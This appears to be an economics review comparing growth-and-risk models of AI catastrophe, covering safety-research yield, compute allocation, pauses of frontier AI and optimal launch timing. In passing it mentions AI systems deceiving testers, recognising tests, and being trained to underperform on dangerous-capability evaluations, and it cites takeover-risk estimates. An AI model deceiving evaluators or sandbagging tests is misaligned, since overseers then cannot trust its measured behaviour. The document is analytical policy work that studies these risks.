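Jones introduces his model with Covid-19, which killed about 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate he puts at around 0.3 percent. People cut back their economic activity, and the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. If Americans effectively paid that much to deal with a 0.3 percent risk, he argues, a similar sum could be worthwhile against an AI risk that many experts think is at least as large. In a 2020 paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he had used an early mortality estimate of 0.44 percent to calculate that society would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

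The comparison makes it plausible that people would give up a lot to avoid a risk of this size. Jones warns that the pandemic was relatively short and that there is little sense that the 4 percent was the right amount. The length matters because 4 percent of one year's GDP, spread over the ten years in his model, is 0.4 percent a year.

The comparison also doesn't help estimate φ or ξ. The 0.3 percent is the mortality that occurred despite the precautions, and we would need the mortality without them to learn how well they worked. Even that would be a poor guide to AI, because people who stay at home in a pandemic immediately lower their own chance of infection, while one person who gives up 4 percent of their income for AI safety hardly changes their own risk. Jones notes that AI companies' actions have huge effects on others and asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

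### Inferring the yield from forecasters' judgments

Gan's scenario uses two judgments from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, that the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under a regime that caps each company's risk. He works out how productive safety research would have to be to explain the difference.

To connect the two, Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start. During the pause, the lab's compute and capability stay constant, and it keeps its usual 5 percent of compute in safety research. Development then follows the full-speed path a year late. He assumes that safety knowledge reduces all later hazard proportionally, at a constant rate σ per month, which he calls the safety yield.

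The two probabilities correspond to cumulative hazards of 1.386 and 0.511. After 12 months of research, the hazard of the whole later path is multiplied by e^(−12σ). The pause adds a little danger of its own, because the existing AI still carries a hazard of 0.00235 a month, which also shrinks as knowledge grows. The yield therefore solves

0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511.

The solution is σ = 0.0861. The pause adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, and the later path adds 1.386 × 0.356 = 0.493. At this σ, a month of ordinary safety research removes 1 − e^(−0.0861), or 8.3 percent, of later hazard, and halving it takes about eight months.

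The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on reading the 40 percent as a 12-month pause, which Gan says is a modelling assumption. Solving the same equation for 24 months gives σ = 0.0445, about half the 12-month value. There is some support for 12 months, because the 40 percent is based on the assumption that the United States stays ahead of China, and the same group estimates that a rival would catch up in about a year if the leader stopped.

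The yield also roughly halves under other readings that keep the pause at a year. If the lab moved its idle capability compute into safety research during the pause, Gan's formulas imply that it would learn 2.16 times as fast, so the yield at the usual level of effort would be correspondingly lower. The regime might also work partly by encouraging safer but more expensive designs, better monitoring, and the withdrawal of models that misbehave, as the AI Futures Project expects. If these measures alone cut the hazard by 39 percent, research explains only the rest of the improvement.

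| Reading of the regime | Later hazard removed per month |
|---|---|
| 12-month pause, usual safety effort, 40% risk | 8.3% |
| 6-month pause | 15.6% |
| 24-month pause | 4.4% |
| 12-month pause, idle research compute moved to safety | 3.9% |
| 12-month pause, other measures cut the hazard by 39% | 4.3% |
| 12-month pause, 30% risk | 11.0% |
| 12-month pause, 50% risk | 5.8% |

The last two rows use Gan's alternative fits. With his hazards held fixed, the rows near 4 percent correspond to about half his fitted productivity. That is too low for any rule to guarantee both his limit on monthly danger and his 12-month limit on delay.

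The two probabilities are weaker evidence than the fit suggests. The AI Futures Project offers them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. It also describes a 40 percent risk as roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. At exactly 1 percent, the three companies would reach the corresponding cumulative hazard of 0.511 in 17 months, less time than the full-speed takeoff takes. The numbers are too rounded to recover the delay the group had in mind.

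### How far apart the two assumptions are

In Jones's baseline, lowering the total extinction risk by 8.3 percent costs about 26 percent of a year's GDP, or more than $7 trillion. Gan gets the same proportional reduction from one month of safety research at 5 percent of compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so 5 percent of one month's bill is about $93 million. Three companies of that size would spend less than $300 million, and Jones's figure is about 25,000 times larger. AI companies will probably spend far more on compute by the time Gan's takeoff begins, but even if they spent a hundred times more, Jones's figure would still be more than 200 times larger.

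If Gan is roughly right, the advice from Jones's model changes completely. Suppose that, with matched units and a 1 percent risk, safety spending is a thousand times as effective as in the baseline. The planner then spends 0.09 percent of GDP a year, or about $25 billion for the United States, and removes 99.8 percent of the mitigable risk. The mitigable share φ then determines how much risk remains, and spending more would reduce it very little.

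Neither number is well supported. Jones sets ξ at 0.5, the middle of a range from 0 to 0.99, and Gan's yield comes from two illustrative judgments. But their assumptions about effectiveness differ by far more than the range of values either of them tries.

### Who gives up the compute

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same yield to study how a lab should divide its compute. The lab starts by using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for serving customers. Gan assumes that half of the lab's learning about safety needs no dedicated compute, for example because staff learn from watching deployed models, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and putting all compute into safety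 makes it 2.74 times as fast.

A regulator caps the services that customers can lose, as a share of what they would have received during the 18-month takeoff. With a cap of 11.5 percent and all the extra safety compute coming from customers, safety's share rises to 14.8 percent and the catastrophe probability falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. A cap of 34.5 percent lowers the probability to 40.9 percent and a cap of 69.1 percent lowers it to 31.2 percent, so each additional percentage point of lost services reduces the risk by less. Under the 11.5 percent cap, a lab that does most of its extra safety research early lowers the risk further, to 51 percent, because early knowledge protects against nearly all of the later hazard.

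The extra compute can also come from capability research, which slows the arrival of each new capability and gives safety researchers more time to prepare for it. At the 11.5 percent cap, each unit of compute moved from capability research cuts the hazard by 25 percent more than a unit moved from customers. But it also delays the finished AI, so customers lose services later. Gan finds that taking compute from customers sacrifices less value if they will receive more than 63.5 percent of all compute once capability research is finished, and that taking it from capability research sacrifices less otherwise.

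The threshold is higher when capability research takes a larger share of compute, because taking compute from it then causes less delay. If that share is above 64 percent, capability research is the better source of safety compute, however much compute customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research. He notes that the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

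The effect of safety spending depends on how productive safety research is. The next table varies that productivity while holding the hazards fixed, and compares the usual 5 percent safety share with a 14.5 percent share taken from customers.

| Productivity, relative to the fitted value | Catastrophe probability, 5% safety share | Catastrophe probability, 14.5% safety share |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 97.9% | 96.8% |
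| One half | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| Fitted value | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| One and a half times | 51.1% | 30.7% |

At the fitted productivity, the extra compute lowers the risk by 17 percentage points. At half that productivity, which is close to the 24-month reading, it lowers the risk by 5 points, and at a quarter by only 1. The probabilities in the middle column also change because lower productivity makes the lab's ordinary safety research less effective.

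Gan finds that the best division of compute hardly depends on the productivity of safety research, whereas Jones's planner can go from spending nothing to spending heavily when ξ changes. These results are compatible because Gan's regulator has already decided how much service customers can lose and only chooses how to use that sacrifice, while Jones's planner must decide how much to give up, which depends directly on what the money achieves.

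### What evidence there is

A planner would ideally have estimates of the probability of catastrophe at several levels of safety effort. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) comes closest to providing them. He puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, the most ambitious, and at 75 percent under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In Plan D, a small team inside a company has limited compute to reduce the risk.

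If effort explains the whole difference in risk between Plan E and Plan A, it removes 91 percent of the risk, so φ is at least 0.91, compared with 0.5 in Jones's baseline. Plan E's hazard is 19 times Plan A's, and a reduction that large would take about 34 months of ordinary research at Gan's fitted yield. But these estimates are one researcher's judgments, and the plans differ in institutional support as well as in the amount of safety work. The estimates also don't include the spending needed to move from one plan to the next, so they can help estimate φ but are of little use for estimating ξ.

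Companies' safety budgets show how much effort they make, but not what it achieves. Gan reports that about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, based on best-effort labels. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Even if 6 percent of Anthropic's entire compute bill had gone to safety, that would be about $1.3 billion a year, less than 0.005 percent of US GDP. Present spending is therefore far below the range where Jones's ξ applies, and we could infer little from a company's return on its current budget about what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve.

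Researchers can measure some intermediate results, such as how often an AI deceives its testers before and after a change in training. To use such a result in a growth-risk model, an economist would need to know how the deception rate in tests relates to the probability of catastrophe. Halving the deception rate might halve that probability, or it might have no effect because the remaining failures are the ones that could cause a catastrophe. The relationship is harder to estimate when an AI can recognise a test. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might train their AIs to underperform deliberately on tests of dangerous capabilities, although it thinks auditors could probably detect this.

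Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with those of a few years ago. Gan treats this as a reason for optimism but points out that it does not give regulators a number they can rely on. If the starting productivity is unknown, a tenfold increase could result in almost any yield.

Research in other fields doesn't supply the missing number either. An economist can compare spending on a disease with deaths from it, or spending on chip design with the speed of chips, because those outcomes recur and can be counted. An AI catastrophe happens at most once, and if it doesn't happen, nobody can tell how much safety research contributed. Other fields may still suggest the shape of the relationship. Gan's square root, for example, reflects the common idea that each extra researcher adds less than the one before. But the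 shape doesn't determine how much hazard the first month of research removes, and the results depend mostly on that.

It is also unclear which dollars count as safety spending. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capability, and suggests requiring companies to publish what they do with their safety compute so that they gain no advantage from using it to build stronger AI. When Gan assumes that a unit of safety compute also advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research, a bigger safety budget makes dangerous models arrive sooner and leaves researchers less time to prepare for them.

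## What happens if frontier AI is stopped or delayed

A planner who thinks safety research is too slow or too expensive can still refuse frontier AI, the most capable systems under development. Whether that is wise depends on what would happen without it. To calculate the break-even risk, Jones has to assume a future without AI, in which consumption grows by 2 percent a year forever, mortality stays at 1 percent, and nothing else can cause extinction.

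### Growth without frontier AI

The table changes only the growth rate in the world without AI. With AI, growth is still 10 percent.

| Growth without frontier AI | Break-even risk, γ = 2 | Break-even risk, γ = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.2% | 44% |
| 1% | 7.3% | 40% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 35% |
| 3% | 3.4% | 31% |

At γ = 2, lowering growth without AI from 2 percent to zero raises the break-even risk by 7.3 percentage points, while raising the growth rate under AI from 10 percent to infinity adds only 2.2 points. A planner who puts the risk at 10 percent refuses AI if the economy would otherwise grow by 1 percent, but accepts it if the economy would otherwise not grow at all.

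The United States grew by 2 percent a year for 150 years without advanced AI, so stopping AI need not end growth. *Longtermists Should Worry About AI Not Being Developed*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, claims that a future without advanced AI is one of "perpetual technological stagnation", which would need some further cause. Falling birth rates are one possible cause, because fewer people means fewer researchers to produce ideas. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that slower population growth may not be such a problem if machines can create ideas. But this slowdown would take decades. If growth continues at 2 percent for 50 years and then stops for good, the break-even risk is 5.9 percent, much closer to the reference case than to the 12.2 percent for immediate stagnation.

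The baseline could also be too low, because people would keep using the AI they already have. If existing AI permanently raises growth to 3 percent, the threshold is 3.4 percent. If growth is 3 percent for 20 years and then returns to 2 percent, the threshold is 4.0 percent.

The justified risk also depends on what mortality would be without AI. An AI that halves mortality justifies a 29 percent risk if mortality would otherwise stay at 1 percent, but only 18.5 percent if ordinary medicine would reduce it to 0.75 percent anyway.

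The run-time rule is even more sensitive. When *Extension for EAs* adds ordinary growth outside the period of AI use and spreads the danger over time, the best run time for a nearly logarithmic planner with 10 percent AI growth and a 1 percent hazard falls from 37 years to 15. For the reference planner, with γ = 2, the same set-up gives a formula. If consumption grows at g₀ without AI and the planner discounts at ρ, the planner switches the AI off when consumption reaches

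c = [(g − g₀)/δ + 1] × ρ/[ū(ρ + g₀)].

With g₀ at zero this is 11/7, as before. With g₀ and ρ both at 2 percent it is 0.64, below today's consumption of 1, so the planner never switches the AI on. AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy a future in which people would have grown richer without AI. The planner now starts only if the hazard is at most 0.62 percent a year, down from 1.67 percent. If a 10 percent risk is spread over 75 years, the planner now uses AI for 14 years, down from 23.

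### Other causes of extinction

*Extension for EAs* points out that a risk of extinction from other causes works like extra discounting. If humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving the year, a unit of welfare next year is worth 0.99 units now. A modeller can therefore add the yearly risk to the discount rate r.

Suppose the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Without AI, r then rises from 2 to 2.1 percent and welfare falls from 325 to 308.9. How this changes the conclusion depends on how AI affects the background risk.

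| Effect of AI on a 0.1% yearly background risk | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Removes it at once | 9.6% |
| Removes it after 20 years | 8.1% |
| Halves it | 7.3% |
| Leaves it unchanged | 5.0% |
| Doubles it | 0.3% |

Background risk is an argument for AI only if AI reduces it. AI could do so by making vaccines faster to produce, but it could also increase the risk by making pathogens easier to engineer. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* accepts that society would change even if technology did not, but adds that stopping technological progress is not always more dangerous than continuing it.

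Estimates of the background risk vary widely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who use the long record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species to put the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids, below one in 870,000 a year. That is too small to affect the break-even risk. Human causes matter more. For their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics.

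Several lower figures come from the discussion of leopold (2019), *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the Effective Altruism Forum post in which Aschenbrenner shared the paper's first version. A commenter, riceissa, started from Toby Ord's estimate of about 19 percent for an existential catastrophe from human causes within a century. Riceissa removed AI and unforeseen risks, reduced the risk from engineered pandemics by an uncertain amount, and got 0.3 to 4 percent, but called the analysis naive. Trammell replied that most of Ord's risk comes from technology that does not exist yet. He supposed, for illustration, that today's hazard is 1 percent a century, and guessed that most of it comes from things like nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. Halting growth might then lower it only to about 0.8 percent.

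| Estimate of non-AI risk | Per year | Break-even risk if AI removes it at once |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Under 0.0002% | 4.9% |
| riceissa, low end: 0.3% a century | 0.003% | 5.0% |
| Trammell's illustration: 1% a century | 0.01% | 5.4% |
| Metaculus, excluding AI: 2% by 2100 | 0.03% | 6.2% |
| riceissa, high end: 4% a century | 0.04% | 6.9% |
| Stern's figure | 0.1% | 9.6% |

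Only Stern's figure comes close to doubling the threshold, and even then a planner who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent would narrowly decide against building it. Putting Ord's entire 19 percent, which includes the risk from AI, into the baseline would give a threshold of 14 percent, but that would count the danger from AI as a reason to build it.

### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument

If existing technology is dangerous, a permanent stop also leaves humanity exposed to a yearly risk that adds up even if it is small. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner argues that stagnation is risky and that growth leads to safety. In a 2024 paper, he and Trammell set consumption aside and ask whether faster technological progress makes humanity more or less likely to survive in the long run.

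One argument starts from the claim that current technology carries state risk, a hazard that lasts as long as we stay at that level of technology. If progress stopped and the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century, a 37 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years, and no chance of surviving indefinitely. Going back to the technology of 1924 would not help much, on this argument, because we would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again.

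This assumes the hazard stays constant when technology does. Riceissa expected it to fall close to zero once nobody was inventing anything dangerous. Another reader, Alex HT, doubted this but agreed it could happen if people kept working on safety, for example by developing clean energy or improving relations between the United States and China. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent and safety work reduces it by 1 percent of its value each year, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving forever without growth.

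Their next premise is that faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. Writing A for the level of technology and Ȧ for its speed of advance, cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. Suppose humanity has to cross a range of technologies in which the hazard is 0.5 percent a year. Crossing it in 50 years carries a 22 percent chance of catastrophe, and crossing it in 25 years carries 12 percent. People might think the faster route more dangerous because the risky technologies arrive sooner. But this only helps if safer technology lies on the other side. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain whether progress speeds up for a while or not.

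The last part of the argument explains why the hazard should fall. A planner can give up a share of consumption for safety, leaving a fraction x. The hazard is

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β,

so technology raises danger with strength α and safety sacrifices lower it with strength β. People value survival more as they get richer, so the planner sacrifices more. The hazard first rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists proposed for pollution and income. Expecting faster growth later also makes the future more valuable, so the planner spends more on safety now.

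In their simulation, with γ = 1.5 and growth of 2 percent, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now and the long-run chance of survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

This result needs γ above 1. In the long run the hazard changes at the rate

−g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1).

In the model, with α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year at γ = 1.5, but by only 0.18 percent at γ = 1.2. At γ = 1 or below, it does not fall fast enough, and catastrophe is eventually certain. The evidence favours a γ between about 1 and 1.5, so γ may be close to the cutoff for humanity's long-run survival in the model. Slow growth also makes catastrophe certain in the model. At γ = 1.5, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time.

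Under the hazard function, the planner can also remove any amount of risk by giving up enough consumption. If some of the state risk remained no matter how much was spent, catastrophe would be inevitable at any growth rate.

### When faster growth raises the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give several conditions under which their conclusion reverses. The simplest is that safety policy changes on a fixed schedule, regardless of technology. In their example the hazard is A·x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^0.8, cumulative risk is 5 and the chance of survival is 0.7 percent. If it grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, the chance of survival is zero.

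Transition risk can also reverse the conclusion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where ζ measures how much more dangerous it is to develop technologies at the same time than one after another. With policy fixed, acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1, as in Jones's case, and raises it if ζ is above 1. If the planner is already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in their simulation and 3 at γ = 2.

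They warn that this wide margin comes partly from assuming that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. That is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not of protective equipment that every laboratory must buy. And if all the danger comes from new technology, stopping completely is the safest choice.

The December 2025 version combines both kinds of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk. *Strategy* (2026), a post on the business blog 2PM, quotes the paper's explanation that this safest rate can be finite if experiments become more dangerous when rushed, but is positive as long as there is any state risk. The post concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting", which goes too far,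 because the safest rate can be positive but very low.

An invented example shows how much this depends on unmeasured numbers. Suppose state risk is 0.1 percent a year and yearly transition risk rises with the square of the growth rate. Total risk per unit of progress is then lowest when the two yearly risks are equal. If transition risk at 2 percent growth is also 0.1 percent a year, the safest growth rate is 2 percent. If it is 0.01 percent, the safest rate is 6.3 percent, and if it is 1 percent, the safest rate is 0.6 percent. An AI that raised growth to 10 percent would push it above all three rates.

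### Does the argument apply to a stop on AI?

The theorem covers speeding up or slowing down all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower risk more than changing the pace of research across the board. They add that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. A stop on frontier AI that leaves medicine, energy and most software alone is therefore closer to the selective policy they allow than to the stagnation they warn against. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly argues that if transformative AI could come soon, several years of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable. The stop could still backfire if the protective technologies depend on AI.

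The time horizon matters too. In the simulation, a ten-year leap immediately raises the hazard from 0.1 to 0.12 percent a year, and the benefits come later. According to the conference slides, concern for the short term can justify slowing down. The reference planner discounts the future, so lower risk over all time is not enough to determine what this planner should do. Alex HT adds that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years and ends in catastrophe, the later, safer period never comes. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspects that the argument fails if the peak in risk is high enough, as it might be with AI, and would rather spend a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth.

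Other objections concern the planner. Carl Shulman, quoted by a reader in the discussion of leopold's post, says that treating safety as a collective choice by all of humanity is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". He argues that a world that made such choices would have no nuclear arsenals. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that fear doesn't disappear as they get richer. Growiec and Prettner add in *The Economics of p(doom)* that AI's values may become fixed before people notice that growth is raising the risk, in which case they may never pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reduce or reverse their result, but say the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. Shulman's examples suggest that such failures are common.

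The 2024 model weakens a separate objection by tying the hazard directly to technology. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model tied existential risk to consumption, although technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. The older approach had some merit, since *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3* notes that ideas in academic papers do no direct damage until somebody uses them. On that view, a country could keep its knowledge and still be safe by not building the dangerous product.

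### Partial and temporary stops

So far, a planner who refuses AI has got a world without it. If only one country stops, a rival may build the AI anyway. Let q be the probability that this happens and p′ the probability of catastrophe if it does. If everyone shares the rival's growth, the break-even risk is

q·p′ + (1 − q) × 4.9 percent.

With an even chance that a rival continues and a 10 percent risk if it does, the threshold is 7.4 percent. If the rival is certain to continue, the threshold is 10 percent, equal to the rival's own risk. Growth and the value of life then no longer affect the planner's decision, which depends only on who would build the AI more safely. If the rival keeps all the growth but everyone shares the danger, the threshold rises to 14.4 percent.

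The rival's risk, p′, may change when a competitor leaves the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that trade off speed against safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes the AI arrive sooner in expectation, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on which side of a cutoff the firms are on. A planner therefore cannot treat p′ as a fixed feature of the technology.

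A stop might also leave weaker AI free to spread. Suppose weaker AI raises growth to 3 percent but adds an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, perhaps by helping people make weapons. The break-even risk is then 8.2 percent if frontier AI would remove that danger, and 3.5 percent if the danger would continue alongside frontier AI.

A temporary stop only delays the planner's gamble on AI. Suppose the planner puts the one-time risk from adopting the AI at 7 percent and a ten-year delay does not reduce it. Welfare is 325 if nobody ever builds the AI, 317.8 if the planner adopts it now and 316.5 if adoption comes ten years later. This planner would like a permanent stop but prefers immediate adoption to a ten-year pause. Above a risk of 9.1 percent, the planner prefers the pause to immediate adoption, even though the pause makes the AI no safer, because people get ten years of ordinary life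 before facing the risk.

The loss from the delay is small, even though these figures include deaths from ordinary causes during it. At a 7 percent risk, the ten-year pause is better than adopting now if it lowers the risk below about 6.6 percent.

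## Whether delaying frontier AI lowers the risk

For the reference planner, a ten-year pause would need to lower the risk only slightly, from 7 percent to about 6.6 percent, to be justified. Whether the risk falls that much depends on what people do during the pause.

The question became practical in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in one country, or in all of them, build AI above a specified level of capability.

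People who favour delay may claim that it postpones the danger, lowers the total danger, or does enough good to justify its drawbacks. Postponement is the easiest to defend, although a pause in one country postpones little if another country carries on. Lowering the total is harder, because a developer who resumes faces the same dangers unless something has changed in the meantime. Even if the risk does fall, the reduction may be too small to justify the pause. A pause that lowered the risk only from 7 to 6.8 percent would leave the reference planner worse off than adopting at once.

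### What has to grow during the wait

In Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff, the danger at each moment is

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S).

F is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. h(F) is the monthly hazard from state risk, or state hazard for short. k(F) is the hazard from transition risk per unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by the pace gives a monthly hazard. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard.

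Suppose first that S never grows. A lab that develops at half speed spends twice as many months at each level of capability, so it accumulates twice as much state hazard. Its total transition hazard stays the same, because the monthly hazard halves but lasts twice as long. For example, suppose state hazard is 0.01 a month and total transition hazard is 0.1. If development takes ten months, cumulative hazard is 0.2 and the probability of catastrophe is 18 percent. If it takes 20 months, these rise to 0.3 and 26 percent.

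Gan finds the same in his simulated takeoff. If safety research achieves nothing and a regulator stretches the takeoff to 30 months by limiting the compute for capability research, the risk rises from 75 to 80 percent. If the regulator instead makes researchers work with AI models that are 21 months old, the risk rises to 92 percent, because that rule slows development most near the end, when the AI is most capable and each extra month is most dangerous.

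So a slower takeoff needs something useful to accumulate along the way. In this model that is mainly safety knowledge.

### The value of one more month

Suppose development has stopped and the lab is deciding whether to wait another month. Its researchers would add an amount m to safety knowledge, which removes roughly the fraction m of all the hazard still ahead, A. Meanwhile the existing AI carries a monthly hazard w. The extra month lowers total risk if

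m × A > w.

At the start of Gan's takeoff, m is 0.0861, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. The first month of the pause removes about 0.119 of later hazard and adds 0.002. Later months remove less because less hazard remains. Gan fitted m by assuming that a 12-month pause cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent, so the 40 percent is not evidence that pausing works.

The test is more informative about how weak safety research could be and still justify waiting. With A and w unchanged, the break-even value of m is 0.0017, about a fiftieth of the fitted value. The margin is wide because Gan assumes that the early AI is fairly harmless and that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. If the early AI were 50 times as dangerous as he assumes, waiting a month would gain nothing even at the fitted value of m.

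The gain also disappears if the lab pauses too late. A pause with the usual amount of safety research raises the risk if it starts at month 15.9 of the takeoff or later, because the AI in use is already dangerous by then and less of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to make safer. The cutoff is month 16.7 if the lab shifts its idle research compute into safety, and month 14.8 if all the compute goes to customers.

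Dario Amodei argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). According to Gan, Amodei thinks slower capability gains could allow another year or two for alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. The next table applies Gan's formula to pauses of one and two years at the start of the takeoff, keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent and varying the productivity of safety research.

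| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a 12-month pause | Risk after a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 40.0% | 18.1% |
| Half | 57.2% | 41.0% |
| A tenth | 72.1% | 69.2% |
| Zero | 75.7% | 76.4% |

Amodei's extra time could be worth a great deal or almost nothing. In the table, a second year at half the fitted productivity achieves about as much as one year at the full value.

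### What ends the wait

Each month of a pause reduces the risk from resuming development and the risk from staying paused by the same proportion. If the first month lowers the total risk, the hundredth does too, but by less. A planner who cared only about this risk would therefore never resume, so the reason to resume must be something else, such as other dangers, deaths from ordinary causes, or rivals.

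Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the safety gained by waiting against the dangers humanity is exposed to meanwhile. A minimal version of the condition needs three quantities. Let p be the probability that launching the AI causes a catastrophe, let p fall at a rate s a year as safety research advances, and let other dangers threaten humanity at a rate h a year until the AI arrives and removes them. Another year's wait removes s × p from the launch risk. It also costs h × (1 − p), because other dangers may destroy a future that the launch would not have destroyed. The planner launches when these are equal:

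p = h/(s + h).

If other dangers pose a risk of 0.1 percent a year and launch risk falls by 2 percent a year, the planner launches when launch risk reaches 4.8 percent. If launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, the planner waits until it reaches 1 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he calls any such estimate very speculative.

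He also worries about selfish developers, who have reason to accept larger risks because they could die of old age or illness while waiting, which is far more likely in any given year than the end of humanity. He concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A technique that lowers a reckless developer's risk from 25 to 19 percent could lead that developer to launch before a more careful one is ready.

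Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the distinction between state and step risk, applies similar reasoning to everyone now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the effects on existing people. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Here the condition is ageing and ordinary mortality, which he expects superintelligence could largely cure.

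In his simplest comparison, launching superintelligence raises people's life expectancy even if the probability of catastrophe is as high as 97 percent. The 97 percent limit holds only if success makes remaining lives about 33 times as long, so that someone with 40 years left could expect about 1,300. If AI only doubled remaining life expectancy, the limit would be 50 percent.

The 97 percent compares launching now with never launching. Allowing for delay makes the answer much more cautious. Suppose that the average person has 40 years left, an annual death rate of 2.5 percent, and would have 1,333 years after a successful launch. The launch risk that maximises expected years of life is then

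p = (0.025 − 1/1,333)/(s + 0.025).

If safety research lowers the risk at a rate of 10 percent a year, people alive today do best if AI is launched once the risk has fallen to 19 percent. The table gives the best wait for them and for a planner who cares only about humanity's survival and faces a 0.1 percent yearly risk from other dangers. These are illustrative calculations, not Bostrom's own results.

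| Risk if launched today | Yearly rate at which the risk falls | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | None | 10 years |
| 10% | 10% | None | 23 years |
| 10% | 50% | 1.5 years | 8 years |
| 75% | 1% | 8 years | 211 years |
| 75% | 10% | 14 years | 43 years |
| 75% | 50% | 6 years | 12 years |

Two planners who agree on how large the risk is and how fast safety research reduces it can still disagree by decades about when to launch. If the risk is 10 percent today and falls at 10 percent a year, one would launch now and the other would wait until the late 2040s. Faster progress on safety doesn't always mean a longer wait, because the safety work finishes sooner.

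Bostrom's fuller models add the rate of safety progress, discounting, a difference in quality of life before and after superintelligence, and utility that rises more slowly as people gain more years. He reports that even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting. In the example above, if the only alternative is never to launch, discounting at 3 percent a year cuts the highest risk worth taking from 97 to 44 percent. If each year after superintelligence is also twice as good, the limit rises to 72 percent. If utility instead rises with the square root of years lived, with no discounting or quality gain, the limit is 83 percent.

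He also considers prioritarian weighting, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off, and finds that it favours launching sooner. One likely reason is that people close to death lose most from delay. In the same example, someone with five years left to live would want to launch at a risk of 66 percent.

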